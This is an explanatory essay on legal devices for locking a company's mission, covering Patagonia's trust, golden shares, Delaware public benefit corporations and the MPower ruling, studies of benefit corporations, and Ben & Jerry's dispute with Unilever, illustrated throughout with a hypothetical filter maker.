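Yvon Chouinard, the founder of the American outdoor-clothing company Patagonia, dealt with the same problem during his lifetime. In a letter on Patagonia's website, he wrote that a buyer might drop the company's values or lay off its staff, and that a stock-market listing would have brought too much pressure for short-term gain. In September 2022 he and his family gave away the whole company instead of selling or listing it. Press reports valued it at about $3 billion.

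Patagonia's *Kicking off its next 50 years, the company is “going purpose” instead* (2022) describes how the company divided its stock. All the voting stock, 2 percent of the total, went to the Patagonia Purpose Trust, which serves a stated purpose rather than named beneficiaries. Delaware has allowed perpetual trusts of this kind since 2008. The other 98 percent, all nonvoting, went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that funds environmental causes and can also support political candidates. Patagonia pays Holdfast whatever profit it does not reinvest, which it expected to be roughly $100 million a year. Holdfast cannot vote for a larger payment. Eldar and Ørberg attribute the split to tax, saying that Holdfast owes no income tax on what it receives because it does not manage the company.

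The Chouinard family still has a great deal of power. It guides the trust that elects Patagonia's directors, sits on the board, and guides Holdfast's giving. The Kenan Institute's *Is Patagonia’s Yvon Chouinard a Stakeholder Capitalist or an Altruist?* adds that a small group of close advisers oversees the trust alongside the family.

The trust also controls changes to Patagonia's charter, as The NonProfit Times' *Patagonia Founder Transfers Ownership To Boost Climate Advocacy* reports. Whoever runs the trust could therefore change the company's purpose, within the trust's terms. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to enforce those terms, so someone appointed by the trust document or a court usually has to. Chouinard's heirs can no longer sell the company and keep the money, even if they care less about the environment than he does.

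### Golden shares

A founder who cannot give the company away can instead create a golden share, a single share with a veto over certain decisions, usually a sale of the company or a change of purpose. Cafédirect, a British fair-trade coffee company with outside shareholders, has given one to a nonprofit, the Guardian Share Company, which can block changes that would compromise the company's social mission. Sanders describes a German version in which the people who run the business hold 99 percent of the votes but receive no dividends, while a foundation holds a 1 percent share with a veto.

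If a clean-water charity held a golden share in Tarn, it could stop the other holders from deleting "affordable" from the charter and block the sale to the rival at $14 a share. But it could not appoint a director or set a price. If the board raised the price of filters by a dollar every year, the charity might never have a chance to use its veto. The special share from the first version of Tarn, which elects three of the five directors, would give its holder far more control over gradual changes like these.

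### Two separate devices

| Form | Who receives the profit? | Who appoints the directors? | Who can change the purpose? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social business (Type I) | The company keeps it; investors get back only their capital | Investors | Investors | Investors; no statute applies |
| Community interest company with shares | Private shareholders, up to 35%; the rest stays with the purpose | Shareholders | Shareholders, but they cannot remove the asset lock | The CIC Regulator |
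| Company limited by guarantee | Usually the company keeps it | Members | Members | Members |
| Cooperative | Members, usually according to use | Members, usually with one vote each | Members | Members |
| Foundation-owned company | The foundation and any other shareholders | The foundation, through its votes | The foundation, within its own charter | In much of Europe, a public authority or court |
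| Company controlled by a purpose trust | Holders of the nonvoting stock | The trust | The trust, within its own terms | A person named in the trust document or by a court |
| Company with a golden share | Ordinary shareholders | Ordinary shareholders | Ordinary shareholders, unless the golden shareholder objects | The golden shareholder |

A company can limit profit or protect control without doing both. A community interest company (CIC) caps dividends, which removes much of the reward for abandoning its mission, but its shareholders still control the board. Novo Nordisk's foundation has secure control of the company, so outside investors can't make it abandon its mission, but the company pays them as much as any other drugmaker might.

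Bosch, Patagonia and Mozilla come close to both limiting profit and protecting control, since nonprofit bodies own nearly all of each company and either control the votes or have handed them to a trust. But Bosch and Patagonia were successful companies that rich families gave away, and none of the three has to satisfy outside investors. Companies that do both and still raise money from investors are rare. One is Better Society Capital, a British firm that finances charities and social enterprises. A nonprofit has 80 percent of its votes, no bank that invests in it can have more than 5 percent, and the firm can pay out no more than half of its cumulative after-tax earnings. OpenAI also did both for several years, with a nonprofit in control and a cap on investors' returns.

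### Owning a company for income or for its mission

The lack of outside investors matters more for some companies than for others. Eldar and Ørberg divide nonprofit-controlled companies by the purpose they serve for the nonprofit. Some, including Novo Nordisk, Bosch, Zeiss, Rolex and Ikea, have no social mission of their own and exist to earn money that the nonprofit spends on its cause. Others carry out the nonprofit's mission through the business itself. Cafédirect exists to buy coffee from small farmers on fair terms, and Mozilla builds software for an open internet. Patagonia does both, since it funds environmental causes and tries to make clothes in a less damaging way.

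Tarn shows why the difference matters to investors. Suppose a foundation controls the board and owns Mara's 30 percent of the stock, and Tarn sells 200,000 filters a year. If sales hold up, raising the price from $20 to $30 would bring in another $2 million a year. If Tarn paid all of that out as dividends, the foundation would receive $600,000 and the fund $900,000. A foundation that spends its dividends on a school would want the higher price, as the fund would. But a foundation whose mission is cheap filters would keep the price at $20, and the fund would forgo $900,000 a year for a mission it may not share.

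Foundations of the first kind still disagree with their investors about timing. A foundation may want dividends now to pay for its grants while investors prefer growth, or the reverse. During the 1990s and 2000s, Novo Nordisk was losing market share and considered mergers with several larger companies. Its foundation refused to give up control without clear evidence that a sale would leave it much better off. The company instead kept working on a risky type of diabetes drug that several competitors had abandoned. That research led to Ozempic and Wegovy, and outside shareholders did extremely well. This is one case, chosen with hindsight, and the Wellcome trustees made the opposite choice for respectable reasons. But in both cases the argument was about how to make the most money over time, which ordinary shareholders also argue about.

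When a company pursues its mission through its business, the nonprofit and the investors want different things, and a company that needs its investors' next payment may give way to them even if they have few votes. Eldar and Ørberg therefore want the nonprofit's board to be independent of anyone with a financial stake in the company, and they want outside checks on whether the company is pursuing its mission. They concede that such checks are hardest where the mission is a public good, such as the responsible development of AI, because nobody has a reliable way to measure it.

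Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, reach a similar view from the investors' side. They looked for companies that take money from profit-seeking investors but let people those investors did not choose override them for a mission sharply at odds with profit. They found only three: the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Cafédirect, which has outside shareholders and a nonprofit with a veto, probably doesn't qualify because Fried and Reiter count only investors who buy shares mainly for the financial return, and many people who buy shares in a fair-trade coffee company presumably want it to pay farmers well. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, have raised billions of dollars from investors who expect a profit.

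## What does a benefit corporation have to do by law?

OpenAI and Anthropic both raise money from investors through a public benefit corporation (PBC), Delaware's version of the benefit corporation. A PBC has ordinary shares and no limit on dividends, and its stockholders elect the board unless its charter provides otherwise. The form mainly changes what directors have to do. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sets out the rules in eight short sections, and ordinary corporate law covers everything else.

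### Three interests to balance

To become a PBC, Tarn Filters would have to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter, such as reducing illness from unsafe wells. Almost anything would qualify, because Section 362 accepts any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people or causes other than the stockholders. Its examples include medical, environmental, artistic and religious effects.

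The directors must then balance three things:

- the stockholders' financial interests
- the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects
- the public benefit named in the charter

Tarn's well-owners would probably count under both the second and third interests, and its factory workers only under the second. The statute does not rank the three interests or define "balance", so a board can strongly favor the purpose in one decision and profit in the next.

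### Two boards and one filter

Suppose Tarn has developed a faster filter that would add $3 million a year to its profit. The filter performs well in most wells, but in a few tests it began to let arsenic through after eight months instead of twelve. One board might delay the launch for a year of further testing and give up the $3 million. Another might launch at once and tell customers to change the cartridge every six months, reasoning that families will get cleaner water a year sooner and that the profit will pay for expansion.

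Section 365(b) would probably protect both boards. It treats directors as having met their fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Both boards studied the tests and the sales forecasts. The directors' only personal stake is their Tarn stock, which does not by itself create a conflict of interest. A sensible person could approve either choice. Directors would lose this protection if they had ignored the test results, or if the deciding votes for delay had come from directors who owned a competing filter company.

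Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and section 367 requires those suing to own at least 2 percent of the shares together. At Tarn that means 20,000 shares. The investment fund owns 450,000 and has an obvious reason to challenge the delay. An employee with 5,000 shares would need colleagues with another 15,000 to join the suit. Mara, with 300,000, could challenge the launch if she thought the board had neglected the well-owners.

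The well-owners could not challenge either decision, because under section 365(b) directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. A family that fell ill could still sue Tarn under ordinary product-liability law, but it could not sue over how the board had weighed the family's interests. Latsonas suggests that Delaware's attorney general could in principle step in. The attorney general has strong powers over charities, but section 367 contains no exception for a public official who owns no shares.

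In a company listed on a national stock exchange, the plaintiffs must own either 2 percent of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. If a private PBC is worth $100 billion, the plaintiffs must own $2 billion of its stock, but they need only $2 million worth once it lists.

Even if a suit succeeds, the directors might not have to pay anything. Delaware lets a company's charter exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith or disloyalty. Under section 365(c), a failure to balance counts as neither bad faith nor disloyalty unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. Mara's realistic hope would be a court order stopping the launch. A charter can also set a stricter balancing rule than the statute does, and OpenAI's gives its mission priority in decisions about safety and security.

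### A report that the board designs

Section 366 requires a PBC to send its stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must give the board's objectives for the public benefit and for the people affected, the standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done.

The board chooses the objectives and the standards. Tarn's directors could set a target of 150,000 filters sold, count the sales and report success, even if half the filters were unused. They would have to show the statement only to the stockholders. The charter or bylaws can require a public report, more frequent reports or an outside standard, but the statute does not.

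Patagonia is a benefit corporation, and Greg Curtis runs the Holdfast Collective, the nonprofit that owns most of it. He told Latsonas that this legal form can slide into "greenwashing completely", partly because managers have so much freedom in reporting on themselves.

### Getting in and getting out

Until 2020, a Delaware company needed the approval of holders of two-thirds of its stock to become a PBC or to stop being one. Faegre Drinker's *New Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law Will Make It Easier* (2020) explains that the legislature cut both thresholds to a simple majority that July. The legislature also abolished the special appraisal rights that had let stockholders who opposed such a change demand cash for their shares at a value set by a court. The prospect of those payments had often deterred companies from converting, according to Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware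 General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020).

The amendments were meant to attract companies to the form, but they also made it easier to leave. Suppose Tarn is a PBC and the fund wants to turn it back into an ordinary corporation. The fund has 45 percent of the votes, so it needs just over 5 percentage points more. Before 2020 it would have needed nearly 22 points more, almost all of the staff's 25 percent. The board has to propose the change first, but the same majority that wants to leave can usually replace the board. PBC status alone is therefore a weak mission lock. Goodwin noted at the time that almost every state with a benefit corporation law required a supermajority, as Delaware had, so PBC status became unusually easy to drop in Delaware.

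### The first court ruling

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, and for thirteen years its courts did not rule on the duties of PBC directors. Then, in 2026, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook decided *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, a dispute over the rescue of MPower, a PBC that lends to international students.

In January 2025 MPower was about to break a promise to its lenders to keep at least $17 million in cash. Two investment funds that already owned about a quarter of its stock offered new money in return for the right to convert nearly $109 million of debt into shares, eventually at $2.25 each. MPower's last funding round, in 2021, had valued its shares at $15.50. The conversion would give the funds nearly 85 percent of the company. Stockholders with more than half of the shares objected and asked for a vote, but a committee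 of three independent directors approved the deal without one.

Stockholders with nearly 30 percent of MPower sued. In an ordinary company, they could have relied on the *Revlon* rule that directors who sell control must seek the best price. Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because it would contradict the statute's instruction to balance competing interests. He left open whether courts should review a sale of control more closely than an everyday decision, since section 365(b) defeated the plaintiffs' claims either way.

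They had conceded that the three directors were disinterested. They complained that the committee should have searched harder for a better deal, which concerned only one of the three interests. Cook also read the phrase about "ordinary, sound judgment" as a version of Delaware's test for corporate waste, under which a company "would literally have to get nothing whatsoever for what it gave", but MPower had received the cash it needed. The claim that the two funds had helped the directors breach their duties also failed, because there had been no breach.

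The plaintiffs eventually argued that the committee had not balanced anything. Cook rejected the argument because they had raised it only in a later brief and offered no facts to support it. He pointed out that they could have asked to inspect MPower's records but had not.

Latsonas wrote a month after the ruling that Delaware's courts had not yet defined the balance. He overlooked the case, but his point still holds because Cook never had to describe a proper balance. Cook also did not have to consider whether the deal was good for MPower's students, because the people suing were investors who wanted a better price.

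### Stricter versions

Many other states follow a model act drafted by B Lab, the nonprofit that also issues B Corp certificates. Under the model, a company must pursue a general public benefit as well as any specific one it chooses. The Illinois General Assembly defines the general benefit as "a material positive impact on society and the environment", judged as a whole against a third-party standard. Directors must consider many interests, including those of the employees of the company's suppliers. The company must also post an annual report on its website, according to Penn State's *Benefit Corporations*. In Rhode Island's version, which appears in Trellis' *Preparation of annual benefit report*, the report must describe anything that hindered the public benefit and explain why the company chose its standard. Under these rules, Tarn would find it harder to report only the number of filters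 it sold.

The company picks the standard, though, and B Lab offers one for free. Nobody has to certify the result. Penn State's *B Lab Statutory Model* shows that a company cannot owe damages for failing to produce a public benefit, and that complaints about this must go through a "benefit enforcement proceeding". Under the model act, directors, holders of 2 percent of a class of shares, and anyone else named in the company's articles or bylaws can start one. Tarn could give that right to an association of well-owners, but would not have to.

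B Corp certification is a private certificate that people often confuse with the legal form. B Lab awards it to companies that meet its social and environmental standards, and audits them periodically. It also asks them to write a commitment to stakeholders into their governing documents, so many certified companies are also benefit corporations. But a benefit corporation does not have to be certified, and a company that loses its certificate keeps its legal form. B Lab can withdraw the certificate from a company that falls short of its standards, but it cannot force the directors to act differently.

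French law requires outside checks. The PACTE law of 2019 created the *société à mission* (roughly, "company with a mission"), a status that an existing company can adopt by writing a purpose and social and environmental objectives into its articles. A mission committee, separate from the board and with at least one employee on it, monitors progress, reports to the shareholders every year, and can demand any document it needs. A company with fewer than 50 employees may appoint one person instead of a committee. An independent outside body verifies whether the company is meeting its objectives, normally at least every two years.

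If the outside body finds that the company has missed an objective, the public prosecutor or any interested person can ask a court to make the company stop calling itself a *société à mission*. This lets people without shares go to court, which neither Delaware law nor the model act does by default. But the only penalty is losing the name. The status doesn't cap dividends or take votes away from shareholders, as the food company Danone found after adopting it in 2020.

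### How many companies use the form?

Nobody knows how many benefit corporations there are. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* finds that at least 41 states and the District of Columbia offer the form, but public records could be verified in only 13 jurisdictions. Those records list close to 7,000 benefit corporations, including 3,057 in Colorado and 2,170 in New York.

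The total overcounts Colorado, where only about 1,000 benefit corporations were in good standing in April 2026. Leaving out the rest would reduce the national figure to roughly 4,800. The total also omits Delaware, which publishes no usable list, although the Grunin Center expects it to be one of the main states for benefit corporations. Most benefit corporations that researchers can identify are private. When the insurer Lemonade went public as a benefit corporation in July 2020, only a handful of others were publicly traded.

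### Permission or obligation?

Defenders of the form emphasize that it lets directors refuse offers. If Tarn were a PBC, its board could turn down the rival's $14 a share simply because the rival planned to double the price of filters. It could probably also accept $12 from a buyer who promised to keep filter prices low, and could say openly that this was the reason. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026), by three partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, concludes from the MPower ruling that an informed and disinterested board with a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility".

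In *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility?* (2025), the law professor Thomas Joo argues that directors already had nearly all of this freedom. Occidental Petroleum decided to spend $50 million on a museum for its chief executive's art collection and pledged another $35 million to run it. Delaware's courts let the plan stand because the board could believe that the museum would bring the company goodwill. In Joo's reading, the craigslist founders lost to eBay because they admitted that they did not want to make more money, and a board that kept quiet about its motives would have been safe.

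If Joo is right, benefit corporation laws give directors a permission that few of them needed and don't address the pressures that actually push companies toward profit, such as paying directors in stock. Even the model act only requires directors to consider other groups, not to act on anyone's behalf. Joo fears the laws create a false impression of reform. He largely agrees with Michael Dorff, a law professor who is more hopeful about the form but still calls these statutes "good reinforcement tools but not good enforcement tools".

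Joo is persuasive about everyday decisions, such as keeping filters cheap or delaying a risky product. He is less persuasive about the sale of a company, where *Revlon* constrained directors and the MPower ruling has since freed the directors of PBCs from that constraint. There is also some value in being able to state the real reason for a decision, since a board that has to justify every act of restraint as a way to raise profit will struggle to defend one that plainly isn't.

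Defenders have a weaker answer to the complaint that the form requires almost nothing. If Tarn were a social business and raised its prices to pay a dividend, it would break its basic promise to investors and customers. As a PBC, it could do this every year and pay out all of its profit, as long as the directors considered the well-owners before deciding against them. Mara might still sue with her 30 percent stake, but she would have to show that the directors were uninformed or had a conflict of interest, or that no sensible person could have agreed with their decision.

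The directors' freedom to refuse a bid also depends on who elects them. The fund and the staff together have 70 percent of the votes, so if they want the $14 a share, they can elect a board that will accept the bid.

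## Do companies with such charters behave differently?

Benefit corporation laws let directors put a purpose ahead of profit. Researchers have to compare companies to find out whether directors do so, but the comparison is difficult because founders choose their own charters.

If a survey found that filter makers organized as public benefit corporations (PBCs) charged 20 percent less than their competitors, their charters might not be the reason. Mara cares about households with bad wells, so she would have kept Tarn's prices low under any charter, and she was also more likely than most founders to choose a PBC. Statisticians call this problem selection. It can also work in the other direction, if companies with poor reputations become PBCs to improve their image.

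A better method is to follow the same companies over time. Say Tarn spends $1 million a year on safety tests, becomes a PBC, and then spends $1.5 million. Over the same period, a similar company with an ordinary charter goes from $1 million to $1.3 million because the rules on arsenic have tightened. Tarn's spending rose by $200,000 more, and researchers using a "difference-in-differences" method would attribute that amount to the new charter. This removes the effect of any lasting difference between the two founders. But if Mara also hired an ambitious head of safety that year, the researchers would attribute that person's work to the charter. Researchers get closest to a fair test when something outside the company, such as a new law, changes its duties or its reasons for choosing a charter.

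### Missing reports

The easiest behavior to check is whether benefit corporations publish their legally required reports. For *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), Murray looked in July 2014 for the reports of 123 benefit corporations formed by the end of 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia. These states required a company to post its report online or, if it had no website, to give a copy to anyone who asked. Murray searched every company website and wrote to the companies without one, all within one week so that none would hear of the study and rush to produce a report.

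Of the 123 companies, 23 had closed or merged. Only eight of the remaining 100 had a report, while Murray had expected between 30 and 60. Excluding the 22 companies that had no website and never replied raises the rate only to about 10 percent.

These companies were very young, and some may barely have been trading. One founder told Murray that her company had not written a report because it had no revenue yet, apparently unaware that the law makes no such exception. Most states had set no specific penalty for failing to report, and customers had no standing to sue over it.

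A larger count five years later was also discouraging. *Benefit Corporations* (Wilburn and Wilburn, 2019) examined 1,530 companies and found that most had published no report and many had no website. Some reports were excellent, but they came from companies that had worked on social responsibility before changing their legal form or that held B Corp certificates. This is the selection problem again, since the companies that reported well seem to have been doing so before they adopted the charter.

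States could make reporting easier to check by requiring companies to file their reports with the state. Minnesota requires public benefit corporations (PBCs) to do this every year, according to its Secretary of State's *Public Benefit Corporation Information*. Delaware PBCs have to send their statements only to stockholders, so outsiders could not repeat Murray's count there.

A published report may still reveal little about conduct. The University of Padua (2025) announced that 85 percent of 1,824 actions listed by *società benefit*, Italy's version of the benefit corporation, had met the goals in their impact reports. Companies could achieve such a rate by setting themselves modest goals.

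### Did investors stay away?

Critics such as Joo think benefit corporation laws change too little. Many people in finance worried instead that investors would avoid a company whose directors could sacrifice returns for a cause.

In *The Future or Fancy?*, Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021) used a full list of public benefit corporations from Delaware's Secretary of State. They found 295 that had raised money between 2013 and 2019, in 707 funding rounds worth more than $2.5 billion. Conventional venture capital firms, including Andreessen Horowitz and Google Ventures, were the largest group of investors. Ten companies received more than half of the money.

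They then compared the PBCs' rounds with those of other start-ups backed by the same investors. The gap in median size was small at first but grew as the companies got older:

| Stage of funding | Median round, PBCs | Median round, other start-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator (short training programs for new companies) | $85,000 | $120,000 |
| Seed | $1.6 million | $1.82 million |
| Early venture capital | $4.52 million | $7.05 million |
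| Later venture capital | $5 million | $21 million |

PBCs still raised less per round after Dorff and colleagues adjusted for company stage, age, industry and year. Investors may have put in less because the legal form was untested. But the form may also attract founders whose businesses need less capital. The figure for later rounds is based on only 75 deals.

The same data offer some support for the suspicion that companies use the form as marketing. A third of the PBCs sold to consumers, and these received about half of the money, roughly $13.7 million each compared with $6.6 million for the others. Investors may think shoppers will pay more for a product from a company with a stated purpose. Dorff and colleagues note that their data cannot show whether the companies were sincere.

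Chen and Mezzanotti (2026), in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, covered a longer period and found investors more willing to fund PBCs. They used Delaware's registration data to count more than 6,000 PBCs registered there by the end of 2024, which helps fill in the Delaware data missing from the Grunin Center's national figures. PBCs made up about 1 percent of the corporations formed in the state since 2013. Among companies founded between 2013 and 2021, 11.2 percent of PBCs raised venture capital within three years, compared with 5.6 percent of other corporations.

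That doubling overstates the advantage of starting out as a PBC, because the higher figure includes companies that began as ordinary corporations and converted later. Among the converts that raised venture capital, nearly 80 percent changed form in the same quarter as their first funding or afterward, so many of them had attracted investors under an ordinary charter. When Chen and Mezzanotti left out the converts and compared companies founded in the same year, the advantage shrank to 2.9 percentage points. It shrank to 2.1 points when they also excluded funding rounds that involved "impact investors", who formally seek social benefits as well as returns. Both gaps are still large, since only about one start-up in eighteen raises venture capital.

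The two studies differ on the size of the rounds. Chen and Mezzanotti report an average of $20.3 million for PBCs and $18.8 million for other companies, while Dorff and colleagues found averages of $7.2 million for PBCs and $16.5 million for other companies. The later study includes deals from 2020 and 2021, and a few very large rounds can change an average substantially. The median deal in that study's whole sample was only about $4.5 million.

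Venture capital firms can usually veto a change of legal form, so they must have accepted most of the conversions that followed their investment. Chen and Mezzanotti reasonably conclude that these investors did not dislike the PBC. They also found that PBC investments were at least as likely as others to end in a stock-market listing, and that no venture-backed PBC had dropped the form before or around its listing. But investors may have accepted the form because they give up so little, since they keep their votes and dividends.

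### Founders follow the money

Chen and Mezzanotti's best-designed test concerns why companies choose to become PBCs. It uses "anti-ESG" laws, which restrict public investment funds from considering environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors or anything else except financial returns. More than 20 US states have passed such laws, starting with Nevada. The laws matter to start-ups because public pension funds supply over 30 percent of the money that venture capital firms raise. Since founders did not choose these laws, if fewer of them form PBCs after their state passes one, it is probably because investors' preferences have changed.

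Chen and Mezzanotti compared start-ups seeking private capital in states with and without such laws, before and after each law passed. The share that incorporated as PBCs fell by 0.9 percentage points, a large drop relative to the average of 1.4 percent. The share of venture capital deals that went to PBCs also fell by 0.9 points, from an average of 1.2 percent. The two groups of states had followed similar trends before the laws, and the decline in new PBCs appeared in the year after a law passed.

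Investors' choices fit the same explanation. After a venture capital firm raised a fund that mentioned social goals, it became 13 percentage points more likely to invest in at least one PBC in a given year.

One weakness of this test is that a state that passes an anti-ESG law may also be changing in other ways that discourage founders from advertising a social purpose. Chen and Mezzanotti looked for the opposite effect in states that passed pro-ESG laws and found none, which they take as a sign that local business conditions were not responsible. But they acknowledge that pro-ESG laws mostly require disclosure and seldom affect how pension funds invest, so this check is fairly weak.

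If they are right, a PBC charter is poor evidence of a founder's convictions, because some founders choose it to suit their investors. The charter's popularity also depends on investor sentiment. Delaware gained roughly 700 new PBCs in 2020 but only about 400 in 2023. The Grunin Center counted 27 new anti-ESG laws across the country in 2025 and four that favored ESG.

### Patents, pay and profit

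Funding data show what investors think of PBCs, but not how PBCs treat anyone else. Chen and Mezzanotti found that PBCs were significantly more likely than other companies to file "green" patents, which cover environmental technology, though no more likely to file patents in general. Some PBCs therefore do behave differently, but the charter may not have caused the difference, since someone with an idea for a cleaner battery has an obvious reason to start a PBC. Chen and Mezzanotti leave open whether PBCs keep their social promises.

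Italian researchers have published more favorable figures. The University of Padua's *Società Benefit in Italia* (2026) reports that benefit companies' revenue grew by 14.6 percent between 2022 and 2024, compared with 5.3 percent for other companies. At the median, they also paid about €3,000 more per employee. Startmag's *How, Where, and Why Benefit Corporations Grow* (2026) adds that employment rose in more than six in ten benefit companies, a share 15 percentage points higher than among other companies.

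Benefit corporations are supposed to encourage conduct such as higher pay. But these figures compare two groups of companies, and a business that is growing quickly and already pays well can more easily afford to adopt a social purpose. Rocca and colleagues (2025) surveyed 118 Italian companies that had converted and found that their main motive was to strengthen the trust of employees, customers and others. Companies that care so much about trust may well have paid better before they converted. Assobenefit, an association for benefit companies, was also a partner in the research behind the pay figures.

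Researchers in Britain used a stronger design, although they studied B Corp certification instead of a legal form. *Signaling Authentic Corporate Social Responsibility and Financial Performance* (Arikan and Tosun, 2023) used difference-in-differences to compare certified and uncertified companies between 2006 and 2019. Return on assets, which is profit as a share of everything a company owns, worsened at certified private companies relative to uncertified ones. A related paper, *Benefit corporation certification and financial performance* (Asma-Arikan and Tosun, 2024), found the decline at certified companies that relied heavily on debt.

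Lower profit could mean that these companies were keeping their promises. Suppose Tarn's return on assets fell from 10 percent to 8 percent after it earned a certificate. Mara might have cut the price of filters for poor households or spent more on consultants and paperwork. The accounts would show the same fall either way. Companies also decide when to apply for a certificate, so some may have applied just as they began an expensive change of strategy.

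The weaker performance may be temporary. Staples and Sharma (2026), in *Social Mission and Startup Survival*, cite another study in which certified companies performed worse at first and then narrowed the gap. They themselves studied whether a legal duty to pursue a purpose makes a new company more likely to fail. They compared the benefit corporations founded in California in 2012 and 2013 with a random sample of ordinary corporations from the same years, and checked which were still legally active in 2025.

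Eighteen of the 99 benefit corporations (18 percent) had survived, compared with 34 of the 138 ordinary corporations (25 percent). The difference was not statistically significant, and Staples and Sharma conclude that a social mission does not materially affect survival. The sample is too small to be that confident. A standard calculation from their numbers gives a 95 percent range from 17 percentage points worse for benefit corporations to 4 points better. The effect on survival could therefore still be serious, though a disastrous one is unlikely.

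### When the law changes for everyone

A change in Nevada's law offers a way around the selection problem. The state gave managers of its companies more freedom to pursue aims other than stockholders' wealth, and the new rules applied to companies already incorporated there whether or not their founders had any social purpose. According to Chen and Mezzanotti, a 2025 study by Bennett, Stulz and Wang found weaker governance and lower investment among the affected public companies.

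This is a warning about giving managers discretion without giving someone the power to check how they use it. Tarn's directors could use that discretion to keep filters cheap, but also to protect their own jobs and avoid difficult projects. The lesson applies only loosely to PBCs, because Nevada gave managers discretion, while Delaware requires PBC directors to balance named interests. The results as summarized concern governance and investment, so they do not show whether workers or customers benefited.

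Chen and Mezzanotti argue that a looser duty may work better for companies that choose it, especially when venture capital firms watch the managers closely. This seems a plausible defense of the form's efficiency, but it is less reassuring about the mission, since those firms watch managers to protect their own investment.

### What can a company that needs billions learn from this?

The best-supported finding about the duty to balance is that it does not deter investors. The findings on green patents and Italian wages are consistent with better conduct, but neither separates the effect of the charter from that of the people who chose it. The reporting studies are more troubling because they show companies ignoring one of the few clear requirements in the statutes.

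PBCs' charters also differ in ways that an average across all PBCs doesn't show. In a summary of *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (2024) for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, law professor Jens Dammann argues that the statute's default rules weaken a PBC's commitment to its purpose. He warns that a PBC can abandon its social goals under investor pressure while keeping its legal form. A PBC whose charter lets a trust elect directors is therefore very different from one that copied the statute's minimum wording, even though both count as PBCs in the data.

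Limits on profit and locks on control depend less on the directors' goodwill. A British community interest company has to respect its dividend cap, and outside investors cannot outvote Novo Nordisk's foundation. These rules clearly stop certain payments and takeovers, but it is harder to establish whether the company then serves its purpose. Grameen Danone still turned to richer customers, and many Danish foundations once gave nothing to their causes. These examples show how a company with such rules can fall short of its purpose, but without comparison groups they don't show how often this happens.

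Choosing between these devices is harder for a company that needs a lot of capital. OpenAI and Anthropic were together worth more than $1.8 trillion in June 2026, by Chen and Mezzanotti's figures, so the PBC form does not prevent a company from raising money on that scale. But most of the evidence about investors comes from far smaller companies. The largest PBC round in Dorff and colleagues' data was $300 million, and investors who put a few million dollars into a shoe company may accept terms they would refuse if they were investing a few billion.

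A strict limit on profit removes the return that attracts outside investors. Locked control lets them keep their dividends, and Novo Nordisk has combined it with a great deal of outside capital. Locked control is therefore more promising for a company that needs billions, though Novo Nordisk is an easy case because it has no social mission of its own that would put its foundation in conflict with the other shareholders.

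## What happened when mission and owners collided?

Novo Nordisk's foundation and its outside investors both want the company to make money. At the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, directors the owner had not chosen used their powers for a cause the owner opposed, and the owner fought back. Hershey, Danone and Etsy each had a different kind of protection for their mission and went through shorter conflicts.

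### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and kept control through special voting shares when it went public in 1984. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50 percent from its peak, and potential buyers were interested. Vermont law expressly allowed directors to consider the community and the benefits of staying independent, but in 2000 the board agreed to sell the company to the consumer-goods group Unilever for $326 million.

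Fried and Reiter describe an unusual condition that Unilever accepted, a board of eleven seats with nine for independent directors who would choose their own successors. Unilever filled the other two, one with the chief executive. It could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to. Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, said of the board, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The directors quote this remark against Unilever in Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

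This board had much less power than an ordinary one. It had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing a product standard, approving an advertisement or licensing the trademark. Unilever kept control of finance, operations and everything else. It also chose the chief executive, through whom it directed the staff, after consulting the board. Mara's special share in Tarn Filters would be stronger in this respect, because a trust that elects three of five directors can replace the chief executive.

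For two decades the arrangement seemed to work. The independent directors say they resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ones. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing the factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board says that it objected because the closure would devastate the local economy and betray the social mission, and that Unilever kept the factory open. If that account is right, the mission lock saved jobs that an ordinary subsidiary would probably have cut. Relations were often tense, and the directors sometimes considered suing Unilever, but the public saw little of this.

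### Ice cream in occupied territory

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under license since the late 1980s. His customers included people in Israeli settlements in occupied territory, and around 2014 activists began pressing the board to end those sales. Anuradha Mittal, who ran a nonprofit called the Oakland Institute, became chair in 2018. Two years later the board told management to plan a withdrawal from the settlements. On July 19, 2021, the company announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022.

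The announcement also said that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had added that sentence against the board's wishes. The independent directors had authority over the social mission, but the people who ran the website worked for the chief executive, so the directors had to give their own version to NBC News. The difference mattered because Israeli law forbids sellers to discriminate by location. Fried and Reiter conclude that Ben & Jerry's could leave the settlements only by leaving Israel.

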